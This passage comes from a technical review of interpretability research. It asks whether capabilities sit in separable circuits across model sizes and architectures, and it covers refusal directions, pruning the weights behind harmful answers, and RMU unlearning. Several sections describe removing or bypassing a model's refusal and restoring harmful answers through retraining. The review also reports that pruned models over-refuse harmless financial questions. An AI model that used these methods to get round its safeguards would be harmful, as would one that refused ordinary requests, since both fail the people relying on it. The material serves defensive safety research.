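The studies also selected and disabled parts differently. Han and colleagues selected 0.1% of neurons and replaced their activations with values from a similar prompt, which leaves a neuron unchanged if it is equally active on both prompts. Li and Subramani began with 10% of the parts for each example and set the chosen ones to zero, which also removes any general function those parts serve. They found the same contrast between neurons and components when they used average activations instead, so setting parts to zero does not explain the contrast.

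None of these comparisons isolates the effect of size on separability. That would require applying the same method to the same tasks in models from one family that vary widely in size but can all do the tasks. The method would also have to work equally well at every size, which EAP-IG may not. When Makou and colleagues limited it to as many edges as ACDC had kept, its circuits solved 24% of the copying problems in the smallest model and 2% in the largest, while ACDC's solved 42% and 88%. A method that works less well on larger models could make their circuits look different even if the mechanisms were the same.

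The prompts in each pair also determine what a circuit can contain. To control for this, Kisako and colleagues asked models either to calculate an expression or just to spell it out in words. These two tasks gave different circuits for the same expression, while calculating with digits and with number words gave similar circuits, so the required skill mattered more than the wording.

Suppose a researcher looked for a toxin circuit by pairing questions about making a toxin with questions about making a harmless compound. The chemistry that both need would largely cancel out, which might leave a small circuit specific to recognizing the toxin or recalling facts about it. Disabling that circuit could stop the model from answering the toxin questions without impairing the underlying chemistry skills. If the researcher instead paired the toxin questions with history questions, the circuit would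 include the chemistry, and disabling it would also impair legitimate chemistry.

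## Whether architecture matters more than size

Models of different sizes often differ in design too, so an apparent effect of scale may come from the design. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that a model's attention type predicts circuit concentration better than its parameter count does.

### Attention heads that share keys and values

An attention head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for that token and each earlier one. It compares the query with the keys to set a weight for each token, then adds up the values using those weights:

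headᵢ = softmax(QᵢKᵢᵀ / √d) Vᵢ

Here d is the length of each query and key, and softmax turns the comparisons into positive weights that add up to 1. In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own keys and values. Grouped-query attention saves memory by having several query heads share one set. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, has 12 query heads per layer but two sets of keys and values, so heads 0 to 5 share one set and heads 6 to 11 share the other.

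Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The tasks were completing a sentence with the right name, continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens, and recalling simple facts, such as the capital of France. For each task, Venkatesh disabled the heads whose loss did the most damage, one after another, and counted how many it took to do 80% of the possible damage. Disabling one set of keys and values in Qwen2.5 affects all the query heads that share it, so the second column gives the number of sets rather than heads for those models.

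| Model | Heads or shared sets in the model | Names | Repeated sequences | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 48 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 112 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Each ablation removes a larger part of a Qwen2.5 model than of a Pythia model, which makes the Qwen2.5 circuits look more concentrated than they are. The two heads that Pythia-1.4B needs for names are 0.5% of its heads, while the one set that Qwen2.5-1.5B needs is 1.8% of its sets. For repeated sequences, the shares are 5.7% in Pythia and up to 10.7% in Qwen2.5. Only factual recall takes a smaller share in Qwen2.5, at 1.8% against 13% in Pythia.

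Even there, the concentrated part is probably not specific to facts. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the most important head for facts is also the most important one for names. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top heads for the two tasks share one set of keys and values. All of these heads are in the first layer (layer 0). *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting the first layer of a transformer badly damages its predictions, while deleting any other single layer barely affects them. The mechanism is therefore sparse and local but not separable. Disabling it to remove facts about pathogens would probably remove much of the model's other knowledge too.

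Where researchers find the bottleneck also depends on their method. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) describes a search for the name circuit in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, using activation patching between prompts with the names swapped. Only one head, in layer 25, was common to all five pairs of prompts. Unlike Venkatesh's ablations, patching tends to leave out parts with a general function. Five pairs are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that layer 0 supports the task without choosing the name.

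### The jump in factual recall

Disabling attention in layer 0 lowered factual accuracy by 36% in Qwen2.5-0.5B, 97% in the 1.5B model and 93% in the 7B model. Venkatesh calls this a phase transition, meaning an abrupt reorganization above a certain size. But Venkatesh tested no model between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, so the change could equally be gradual. The paper also gives inconsistent counts of the ablations needed to break factual recall in the smallest model, with eight in the text and one in the table.

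Venkatesh also found that the Qwen2.5 circuits were more stable. The same heads mattered whether the test used all the facts a model knew or only those that every model in its family knew, while in Pythia-6.9B the top head moved from layer 4 to layer 16. But the two sets of facts overlapped much more for Qwen2.5. The shared facts made up 70% of what Qwen2.5-7B knew and only 24% of what Pythia-6.9B knew. In Pythia-160M, where they made up 92%, the number of heads needed was the same for both sets.

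### What two model families can establish

Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, as Venkatesh acknowledges. The factual prompts differed too, since Pythia had sentences to complete and Qwen2.5 had questions to answer. Testing more sizes from these two families wouldn't separate the effect of architecture from that of training, because each added model would have its family's combination of the two.

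Training can change how concentrated a capability is, even when the architecture stays the same. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) compared instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with models of the same size and family trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Mishra measured how much disabling each attention head raised the loss on the final answers to maths problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, one head accounted for 97% of the total effect in the DeepSeek-trained model and 26% in the instruction-tuned one. However, the effects were tiny because the models had already stated the answer in their reasoning.

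A third and fourth model family provide a better test of Venkatesh's explanation. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) gave six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" and replaced each attention head's activation with its activation from a prompt with the numbers swapped. They scored each head by the fraction of the difference between the two prompts' outputs that this replacement restored.

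| Model | Highest head score | Second-highest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.08 | 0.07 |

They concluded that one or two heads produce the answer in the Qwen models, while Llama and Gemma spread the task across many parts. The scores support this for Gemma but not for Llama, whose top head stands out more than that of Qwen2.5-7B. They also examined the two directions in which the activations vary most. In the Qwen models, "yes" and "no" prompts became distinguishable along these directions only after the layer with the top head. In Llama they were distinguishable two layers earlier than that, and in Gemma several layers earlier. The answer could still be present earlier in the Qwen models along some other direction, which a probe could check.

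Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B both use grouped-query attention, so if this difference between families is real, grouped-query attention alone can't produce localized heads. Bhardia and colleagues suggest that localization may depend on the model family or training.

Comparing models within one family removes many of these differences, but the method of measurement can still predetermine a result. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that 19% of heads in Pythia-160M and 17% in Pythia-410M do identifiable specialized work, so the number of such heads grows with size while their share stays about the same. But these figures come from examining only the top-ranked 21% of heads in each model, so neither share could have exceeded 21%.

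### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, size can mean two different things. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The layer's output is

y = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x),

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its routing weight, which is zero for every expert the router doesn't choose. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. Developers can therefore add experts without adding much computation per token.

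In small networks, dividing the same capacity among more experts reduces superposition. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) extended Elhage and colleagues' model by dividing 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Features in different experts can't interfere, and the number of features per dimension fell as the number of experts rose. But the undivided network reconstructed its inputs more accurately, because it used superposition to represent more features. Some of the reduction therefore came from representing fewer features, although the accuracy gap narrowed with more experts.

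Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in 12 language models, using sparse probes for 58 concepts. A single neuron identified a concept more accurately in mixture-of-experts models than in dense ones, which use all their parameters for every token. The advantage was larger in models that use a smaller fraction of their experts at a time. OLMoE, with 7 billion parameters in total, also did better than the dense OLMo-7B, so total size doesn't explain the result. The comparison favours mixture-of-experts models in one respect, because Herbst and colleagues took the best result from any expert in any layer, which gave these models many more chances to succeed. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it.

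### What the experts specialize in

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found in *RouterInterp* that experts usually handle many unrelated subjects. For each expert in one layer of two models, they took the 20 features that best predicted its use, then grouped all the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert's 20 features fell into about 11 clusters on average, compared with 1 for a specialist in one subject and about 17 for random assignment. A developer who wants to remove a subject such as virology may therefore not find a single expert to delete.

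They offer two explanations. Unrelated features seldom occur together, so they can share an expert with little interference, just as rare features can share a dimension. Training also usually penalizes a router for sending most tokens to a few experts. If a batch of training text is mostly about medicine, this penalty pushes the router to spread medical tokens across many experts. Batch size and the strength of the penalty could therefore affect specialization even with the same number of experts.

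Researchers disagree about whether routing follows topic or surface form, partly because the answer changes with depth. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) point out that a router sends tokens with similar activations to similar experts, whatever makes the activations similar. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" went to many of the same experts in everyday text and in code, but in later layers the experts increasingly differed. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) followed tokens through several layers and found that a colon takes different routes in a Python type annotation, before an explanation and in a time of day. Each expert serves many purposes, but the sequence of experts is specific to how the token is used. Anderson similarly argued that brain regions combine differently for different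 tasks.

Herbst and colleagues found that many experts have narrow functions, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. One expert in Qwen3 responds to the names of Iranian administrative districts. Broad subjects are easier to find among the neurons inside experts than in whole experts. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) selected the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most to text in each of several domains, including mathematics, medicine and code. Across six models, the selected neurons overlapped by 58 to 74% between two samples from the same domain and by 15 to 24% between different domains. Neurons selected at random would overlap by about 6%.

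Neurons important to only one domain were concentrated in 13 to 23% of the experts, but those experts also served other domains. Deleting whole experts would be a crude way to remove a subject, unless developers had assigned dual-use data to particular experts during training. Question format also mattered. Averaged over several selection sizes, the neurons for multiple-choice questions and for written answers overlapped by only 35% when the content was the same, compared with more than 60% within each format. A developer who searched using multiple-choice questions about pathogens could miss many of the neurons that the model uses to write instructions.

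### Transformers with most weights at zero

Developers can also limit connections directly by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Mixture-of-experts models are sparse in a different sense, because they skip whole experts, but nearly all the weights within each expert are nonzero.

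Gao and colleagues then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple coding tasks, fixing everything outside the circuit at its average activation. Circuits in a weight-sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same prediction loss.

One circuit closes a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another has a positive or negative output depending on whether the mark is double or single. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit has only nine connections, but its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 in total, so most of their connections are outside the circuit and they may also contribute to other tasks. Disabling a circuit badly impaired the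 model's performance on that circuit's task, but that test alone doesn't establish how much it impaired other abilities.

Size helped these models in a way that fits the argument from spare capacity. When Gao and colleagues kept the total number of weights fixed and allowed fewer to be nonzero, circuits became smaller but predictions got worse. When they instead widened the model and kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, circuits became smaller and predictions improved. Doubling the width this way gives the model twice as many neurons with half as many connections each. The limit on connections acts somewhat like the pressure on brains to use less wiring. Ordinary transformers have no such limit, so the benefit of size may not carry over to them.

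Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect weight-sparse models to match the abilities of the best dense ones. As a partial alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became more likely to use the other mark.

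### What a comparison across sizes must hold fixed

These results show that design and training can affect how isolated a mechanism looks, but not that architecture generally matters more than size. To compare the two, researchers would have to train models of several sizes with each type of attention, using the same data, tokenizer and training recipe, and repeat the training with different random seeds. They would also need to specify whether the larger models add width, depth or experts, and in mixture-of-experts models, keep the fraction of experts in use the same.

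Competence is harder to hold fixed, because a larger model trained on the same text usually predicts it better. Researchers can compare the models twice, once after equal amounts of training and once at checkpoints where they perform equally well on the task. If the circuits differ only in the first comparison, competence is a more likely explanation than size.

Researchers must also disable parts large enough to have a measurable effect. Mishra found that the effects of single neurons were too small to measure reliably in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, while groups of about 100 gave reproducible results. A hundred neurons are a smaller fraction of a larger model, so researchers should report results for both equal numbers and equal fractions of neurons. They also need to test other abilities, or they could mistake a general bottleneck like the one in Qwen2.5's first layer for an isolated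 capability.

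## Whether producing harmful answers depends on its own set of weights

Refusing to write malware and writing it are different behaviours, so each could depend on its own parts of the network.

### The refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's activations. Removing the direction suppresses refusal of harmful requests, and adding it makes models refuse harmless ones. They found this in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, so refusal can be simple to control even in fairly large models.

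*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two later results that complicate the finding. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a model that has stopped refusing may still represent a request as harmful.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests too vague to answer and of tasks the model has no means to do. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for different kinds typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect of making the model refuse more requests of every sort, including harmless ones. Some refusal features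 were common to many kinds of refusal, while others were specific to a subject or a style of refusing. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, the models still refused about 30 to 50% of the vague or impossible requests.

These studies concern whether a model answers a harmful request. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines which weights a model needs to write the harmful answer once it no longer refuses.

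### Scoring each weight

Orgad and colleagues worked mainly with three models that had been through safety training: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They collected each model's answers to 412 harmful requests after removing its refusal. For every weight W, they then calculated

I(W) = W · ∂L/∂W, where L = −log p(answer | request).

L is the loss on the harmful answer, which is low when the model finds that answer likely. The gradient ∂L/∂W plays the same role as in attribution patching, but for a weight instead of an activation. Setting the weight to zero changes it by −W, so L changes by about −I(W). A negative score therefore means that removing the weight would raise the loss, so the weight supports the harmful answer. Orgad and colleagues averaged the scores over all the answers and considered only weights with negative averages.

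The scores are estimates, for the same reason as in attribution patching. But the calculation doesn't require matched pairs of prompts. It also ranks individual connections instead of neurons, so it can separate abilities that use the same neurons through different connections.

Many of the weights that support harmful answers also support everything else the model writes. To find those, Orgad and colleagues scored every weight again on 412 ordinary instructions and answers. This time they ignored the sign, because they wanted to protect any weight with a strong effect on ordinary tasks. The weights to remove are

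S(p, q) = S_harmful(q) − S_ordinary(p),

where S_harmful(q) is the fraction q of weights that most support harmful answers and S_ordinary(p) is the fraction p that matter most for ordinary ones. Orgad and colleagues set the weights in S(p, q) to zero, which is known as pruning. The table shows four invented weights, with scores far larger than real ones.

| Weight | Value | Gradient on harmful answers | Score | Importance for ordinary answers | Result |
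|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.40 | 0.02 | Pruned |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.30 | 0.35 | Kept, because ordinary answers need it |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.28 | 0.01 | Kept, because it doesn't support the harmful answer |
| 4 | 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.009 | 0.01 | Kept, because its effect is too small |

In Qwen2.5-32B, q was 0.0007% and p was 0.007%, so the protected set was ten times as large as the set of candidates. Subtracting the protected weights from the candidates already makes it likely that pruning will do little damage to ordinary abilities. The harder test is whether pruning the remaining candidates is enough to stop harmful answers.

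### How well pruning worked

Orgad and colleagues pruned about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's weights, which would be 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. In Llama, the candidates for pruning made up 0.004% of the weights. If the reported range applies to Llama, at least three quarters of these candidates were also important for ordinary answers, so the pruned weights are the small unshared part of a mechanism that harmful and ordinary answers mostly share.

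They tested the models on new requests in five categories: adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violations. An automatic grader called StrongREJECT scored each answer from 0 to 1, based on how willing the model was to answer and how specific and relevant its information was. Pruning lowered the scores under every method of bypassing refusal that they report. A pruned model that could still refuse usually went back to refusing. If they had also removed its ability to refuse, it often answered harmful requests with incoherent text.

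The reduction was smaller in the hardest test, which used the new requests and both removed and bypassed refusal. Pruning cut Llama's score only by about half, from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned 14B and 32B Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. On requests from the same collection as the pruning examples, the best settings lowered the three models' scores by 82 to 95%, while lowering their trivia test scores by at most 5 points. Testing on requests similar to the pruning examples therefore makes the removal look more complete than it is.

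The pruned models mostly kept their ordinary abilities. Llama's accuracy on the trivia test TriviaQA fell from 68% to 64%, and its average on a set of reasoning tests fell from 63% to 58%. Qwen2.5-14B lost about 4 points on each. Instruction following declined most, largely because the pruned models refused too often.

Two controls tested whether the choice of weights mattered. In the first, Orgad and colleagues pruned random weights, matching the original set's typical weight size and the number pruned in each part of the model. This changed neither harmful answers nor ordinary abilities, but the test is easy to pass because hardly any single weight in a large model matters much. In the second, more demanding control, they kept the top-ranked candidates and pruned the same number of weights ranked just below them. Harmful answers fell by less than with the original set, and the gap was widest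 when refusal had been removed. In Llama, pruning these lower-ranked weights also damaged instruction following more than pruning the original set did.

The pruned weights are necessary for many harmful answers but can't produce them alone. When Orgad and colleagues kept only those weights and set the rest to zero, the model stopped working altogether.

### What the pruned weights are for

Orgad and colleagues found that pruning the weights selected for any one type of harm also substantially reduced harmful answers of other types. For example, they selected weights using only malware requests, then tested the pruned model on privacy violations. They first removed any request that belonged to both categories, such as one for malware that steals personal data. The sets of weights for malware and physical harm overlapped considerably, but neither overlapped much with the weights for answering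 trivia questions.

This transfer makes it unlikely that the pruned weights hold the skill of writing malware. Hate speech requires no programming, and the pruned models still did well on ordinary coding tests. The weights more likely support something all these answers share, such as continuing with the kind of answer the model has learned to refuse. If so, pruning them would stop a model from complying with an openly malicious request, but not from finding a flaw in software for someone who seems to want it repaired. The sharing has limits, since pruning these weights did not reliably prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of bad advice makes a model misbehave more widely.

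The effect on financial advice supports this interpretation. Models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading. Orgad and colleagues asked the models harmless financial questions before and after pruning.

| Model | Long answers before | Long answers after | Refusals before | Refusals after | Apologies after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 70.1% | 0.0% |
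| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.7% | 93.3% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.8% | 89.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 45.9% |

Llama stopped answering most of the questions. The Qwen models' answers usually began with an apology. None of the standard tests would have revealed this damage. A biologist who asked a pruned model about ordinary microbes might get similar refusals or apologies.

Orgad and colleagues also applied the same method to factual knowledge, but they couldn't remove it without harming other behaviour. They suggest that recalling facts relies on general language processing, which harmful answers also need. This result helps to show that the method doesn't find a separable set of weights for every ability it targets. It is weaker evidence about whether a developer could remove a few facts about one toxin, because the test concerned factual knowledge in general.

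### The effect of alignment training

Alignment training teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Orgad and colleagues compared models before and after this training. They pruned different numbers of weights from each model and recorded the largest fall in harmful answers they could get without lowering TriviaQA accuracy by more than 5 points. With refusal bypassed, the fall was 47.5% in the original Llama-3.1-8B and 92.2% in the aligned version. The table's last column shows the result when they also removed refusal, which they tried only on models trained to follow instructions.

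| Model | Training so far | Reduction, refusal bypassed | Reduction, refusal also removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pretraining | 47.5% | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Alignment | 92.2% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Pretraining | 93.5% | |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Alignment | 96.3% | 95.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Pretraining | 18.3% | |
| Mistral-7B | Instructions, no explicit safety training | 65.5% | 12.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | Pretraining | 37.1% | |
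| OLMo-3-7B | Mid-training | 46.4% | |
| OLMo-3-7B | Long texts | 70.4% | |
| OLMo-3-7B | Example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | Preferences between answers | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B | Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

The OLMo-3 models are the most informative because they are successive checkpoints of one model, so size and architecture stay the same. After training on example answers, most of the apparent separation depended on refusal, and it shrank to 38.5% once refusal was gone. After the next stage, which taught the model to prefer some answers over others, pruning also worked without refusal. Reinforcement learning then seems to lower the figure, but the last two stages reach 94.1% and 95.6% with a budget of 10 points instead of 5.

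Orgad and colleagues propose that separation develops in two steps, with a model first learning to refuse and further training then gathering the critical parts of harmful answering into a small set of weights. They acknowledge that the comparison can't distinguish the effect of preference training from that of additional training of any kind. Mistral provides some evidence that safety training has a specific effect, because harmful answers remained hard to separate after it learned to follow instructions without safety training. However, it is a single model from another developer.

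The Qwen models are an apparent exception, because pruning worked nearly as well before alignment as after it. The pretrained 14B model already refused or gave warnings in 48% of its answers, so its pretraining data probably contained examples of refusal.

These results suggest a cause of separability other than spare capacity. Safety training teaches a model to refuse requests for hate speech and malware alike, so the model could develop weights that matter for harmful requests in general, even though the skills those requests call for have little in common. If so, developers can make compliance with harmful requests more separable without making the model larger.

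### The effect of size

Orgad and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, all with alignment training, and found that separation improved with size. At 1.5 billion parameters, they couldn't reduce harmful answers without a similar loss of trivia accuracy. At 7 billion, they could, but the loss of accuracy was still significant. Separation was best in the 14-billion and 32-billion models.

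However, the improvement stops at 14 billion parameters. With a budget of 5 points, pruning reduced harmful answers by 96.3% in the 14B model and 94.0% in the 32B model. When Orgad and colleagues also removed refusal, the reductions were 95.2% and 90.8%. The reduction was also greater in the 14B model at larger budgets.

Results on new requests also give no sign that separation keeps improving beyond 14 billion parameters. After pruning, the 32B model scored 0.46 in the hardest test, compared with 0.13 for the 14B model. Orgad and colleagues also ran four tests on both models that bypassed refusal in other ways. In two of them, pruning reduced the two models' scores by amounts within about two percentage points of each other. In the other two, it reduced the score by 88% and 59% in the 14B model but by only 76% and 32% in the 32B model. They chose the pruning settings separately for each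 model and caution against reading much into differences between models.

Part of the earlier improvement may come from refusal. The comparison across four sizes bypassed refusal but didn't remove it, so a pruned model could start refusing again, and the grader would count that as a reduction in harmful answers. If larger models learn to refuse more thoroughly from the same safety training, they will look more separable even if the weights for writing the answer are no more distinct. Across models and budgets, the reduction in harmful answers had a correlation of 0.66 with the increase in refusal. Even with refusal bypassed, the unpruned 14B model scored only 0.17 out of 1, so its 96.3% reduction was a drop of 0.16.

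Orgad and colleagues report results with refusal removed for the 14B and 32B Qwen models but not for the two smaller ones. Repeating that test at all four sizes would show how much of the trend remains without refusal. It would also help to measure ordinary abilities other than trivia accuracy, the only one in the size comparison.

The 32B model had more candidate weights than the 14B model, but they made up a smaller share of its total. There were roughly 140,000 in the 14B model (0.001%) and 220,000 in the 32B model (0.0007%). The neurons that Dravid and colleagues matched between models followed the same pattern. However, two models with separately chosen settings can't establish a trend.

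### Where the weights are

Orgad and colleagues tested whether the mechanism is concentrated in one part of the network as well as sparse. They pruned the selected weights in only one stretch of layers, and counted the stretch as successful if the resulting harmfulness score was within 0.05 of the score from pruning them in all layers.

The researchers began the search with the first and second halves of the model. If one half was enough, they divided it again, and finally trimmed single layers from its ends. If neither was enough, they tried other stretches of half the layers and, if one worked, stretches of a quarter. They ran the search once for refusal and once for harmful answers.

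| Model | Layers | Neighbouring layers needed for refusal | Neighbouring layers needed for harmful answers | Score after pruning all layers | Best score after pruning half the layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 5 | 16 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 6 | More than 24 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 7 | More than 32 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

Refusal fits in five to seven neighbouring layers, or 11 to 16% of each model. The mechanism for harmful answers is sparse but spread over more layers. In Llama, pruning within a stretch of 16 layers was enough to suppress it, but pruning within the best stretch of eight only lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.61. In the Qwen models, no half of the layers was enough.

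The two searches are not quite comparable because, for refusal, Orgad and colleagues used an existing method that prunes about 2,600 times as many weights as their own. Even a few layers therefore contained far more pruned weights than the whole model did in the search for harmful answers. Pruning half the layers also leaves many of the selected weights in place, so a poor result might mean that too few of those weights were pruned, regardless of which layers they were in. Researchers could test whether the number of pruned weights or their location explains the result by pruning the same number of selected weights spread across all layers.

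Another method, activation patching, locates harmful answers in the late layers. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (Ganguli and Moraffah, 2026) applied it to six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that differed in a few words. The paper measured how far each patch moved the model's next-token prediction towards its prediction for the harmless prompt. Patching late layers had the largest effects, mostly through their MLP blocks. The effect covered more layers in larger models and was a brief spike near the end in smaller ones.

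This is consistent with the layer search, because the two methods measure different things. Replacing activations shows where the difference between two prompts affects the next token, and late layers are closest to that output. An aligned model's next token after a harmful request is often the start of a refusal, so the measure mixes refusing with answering. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that a very sparse set of neurons controls harmful answers, but their evidence is that no small group of neurons had a significant effect by itself. That result would fit a mechanism spread over many neurons at least as well as a sparse one.

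If the spread over more layers holds in larger models, harmful answering would become less local with size. The layer search on two Qwen models gives weak evidence of the same trend, since the best half of the layers came closer to the full effect in the smaller model. Separability and locality could change in different directions as models grow, but neither study tested enough models to tell.

### What the model still knows

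A content moderation system needs to recognize harmful material without producing it. Orgad and colleagues therefore tested whether pruned models could still classify a request as harmful and generate an explanation of why. The pruned models tended to refuse these tasks as well, so the figures below come from tests that bypassed refusal.

| | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after | Qwen2.5-14B before | Qwen2.5-14B after |
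|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmful requests called harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |

The models kept most of their understanding, but Qwen's explanations became noticeably worse, and Llama called nearly a third of harmless requests harmful. When Orgad and colleagues removed refusal, the models wrote more harmful answers but also explained harm less well. One version of Qwen said that a request for instructions to build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, was harmful because building one would be expensive and take a long time.

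The models also differed in which abilities they could lose separately. In Qwen2.5-14B, Orgad and colleagues could remove much of the ability to detect harmful requests while leaving most other abilities intact. In Llama, detection, trivia accuracy and coherence declined together, and all three collapsed with enough pruning.

Retraining provides the clearest evidence that the knowledge remains after pruning. A small amount of further training on harmful examples largely restored the pruned models' harmful answers. The models could hardly have learned everything they needed to answer new requests from so few examples, so most of it must still have been there.

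Retraining did not fully restore the harmful ability. After it, refusal was bypassed and a second grader rated each answer from 1 to 10 for how useful it would be to a malicious user. The median for unpruned models was 9, while more of the pruned models' answers scored between 1 and 4. When asked to design a tool that writes fake reviews, the unpruned Llama described the tool's features in detail, while the pruned one gave only a name and a one-sentence description. StrongREJECT scored these answers 0.95 and 0.81, so it can overstate how much harmful ability has returned.

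The pruned models therefore kept much of their harmful capability. Orgad and colleagues mainly separated the ability to write out harmful knowledge in response to harmful requests from the models' ordinary abilities. Pruning protects better against users who can only send prompts than against those who can retrain the model. Defending against retraining would require removing the knowledge itself, which is the aim of unlearning.

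## Removing a capability from a finished model

Most unlearning methods train a finished model a little further so that it does badly on text about an unwanted subject but behaves as before on everything else. These methods don't require knowing where the model stores its knowledge of the subject. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a widely used example, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), along with a test of dangerous knowledge. The test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions about knowledge that leads up to the most dangerous material or is close to it, so that publishing the test would not spread that material.

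### How RMU works

RMU starts with two copies of the model, one frozen and one that training will change. The developer picks a layer and a random direction u of length 1, which stays the same throughout. On text about the unwanted subject, such as virology papers, the forget loss is

L_forget = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²,

where h(t) is the changing model's activation at that layer for token t, and c sets how far along u the activation should go. On harmless text from Wikipedia, the retain loss is

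L_retain = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²,

where h₀(t) is the frozen copy's activation. Training reduces L_forget + α·L_retain, and a larger α protects the harmless text more.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, so the target is (6, 8). If a token about a virus starts at (1, 2), its forget loss is 5² + 6² = 61. If a harmless token drifts from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1), its retain loss is 0.01, or 1 after multiplying by an α of 100. Training moves every token about the subject towards the target, so later layers have less and less to distinguish one question from another. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) suggests that RMU works when c exceeds the length of the original activation, which is about 2.2 here.

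RMU changes the weights in only three neighbouring layers to save memory, not because the knowledge was found there. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, where guessing would give 25%. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

| Model | Biosecurity, before and after | Cybersecurity, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
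| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

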